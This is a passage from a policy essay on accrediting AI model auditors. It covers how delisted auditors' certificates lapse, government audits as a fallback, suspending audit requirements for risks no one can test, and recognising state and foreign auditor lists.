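Some of a removed auditor's certificates may still be sound, so what happens to them should depend on why the auditor left the list. The table gives one possible set of rules.

| Why the auditor left | Its certificates | Federal contracts that rely on them |
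|---|---|---|
| It closed or gave up the work | Stay valid until they expire or the model changes substantially | Continue |
| One of its tests stopped working | Findings from that test lapse after 90 days | Continue, with limits on the affected uses |
| Careless audits | Lapse after 90 days unless another auditor confirms them | Continue during the 90 days, with high-risk uses checked first |
| Fraud that the developer did not know about | Lapse after 90 days | No new orders until another auditor has reported |
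| Fraud with the developer's help | Lapse immediately | The agency may suspend or end them |

The FRONTIER Act would give a company that had just become a very large developer at least 90 days to hire an IVO, and a developer whose IVO lost its licence should get about as long to replace it. Eighteen months, which ACICS's colleges had, would be too long to rely on a certificate that may be wrong. An immediate cut-off would punish honest developers and the agencies that use their models. A new auditor could not finish a deep audit in 90 days, but it could review the old auditor's records, repeat the most important tests and issue a temporary certificate.

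### When no listed auditor is available

A developer with no available auditor should be able to ask for a government audit, much as an unaccredited school could ask for a state investigation under the 1952 GI Bill. Stein and colleagues think public bodies may need to do more of the auditing themselves when risks are high and developers are few. An office with staff who can conduct audits could also remove a bad auditor without leaving that auditor's clients with no one to audit them.

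Developers should not be able to use a government audit to avoid a strict private auditor. To qualify for one, a developer would have to show that every listed auditor with the right scope and no conflict of interest had turned it down or could not start within, say, 90 days. The developer would pay about what a private audit costs, since a cheaper government audit would take clients from the auditors the list is meant to encourage.

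Sometimes neither the auditors nor the government would have the staff or a reliable test to examine a particular risk. Agencies should then suspend the audit requirement for that risk for a fixed period, announce the suspension publicly and keep the model out of uses where the risk could do serious harm. This would be more honest than accepting a certificate from an auditor that could not have found the problem.

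### State and foreign lists

An auditor may eventually want recognition from the US federal government, California and Singapore. Proving its competence separately to each would waste money and favour large firms. But if the federal government automatically accepted every other government's list, auditors would apply to the easiest one, just as weak colleges look for lenient accreditors.

The office could accept other governments' work one subject at a time. Blind-test results would transfer most easily, because several governments could agree on one laboratory and each set its own pass mark. An applicant that California had vetted for conflicts of interest could skip that check if the state's rules were at least as strict as the office's. Security checks would transfer less well between countries, particularly for audits that involve classified information about weapons.

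Acceptance should also depend on sharing information about removals. If California or Singapore removed an auditor, it would have to tell the federal office within a few days and hand over the evidence. The federal office would do the same for them. It should still decide each case itself, since another government may have removed the auditor over a missed fee or under pressure from a developer.
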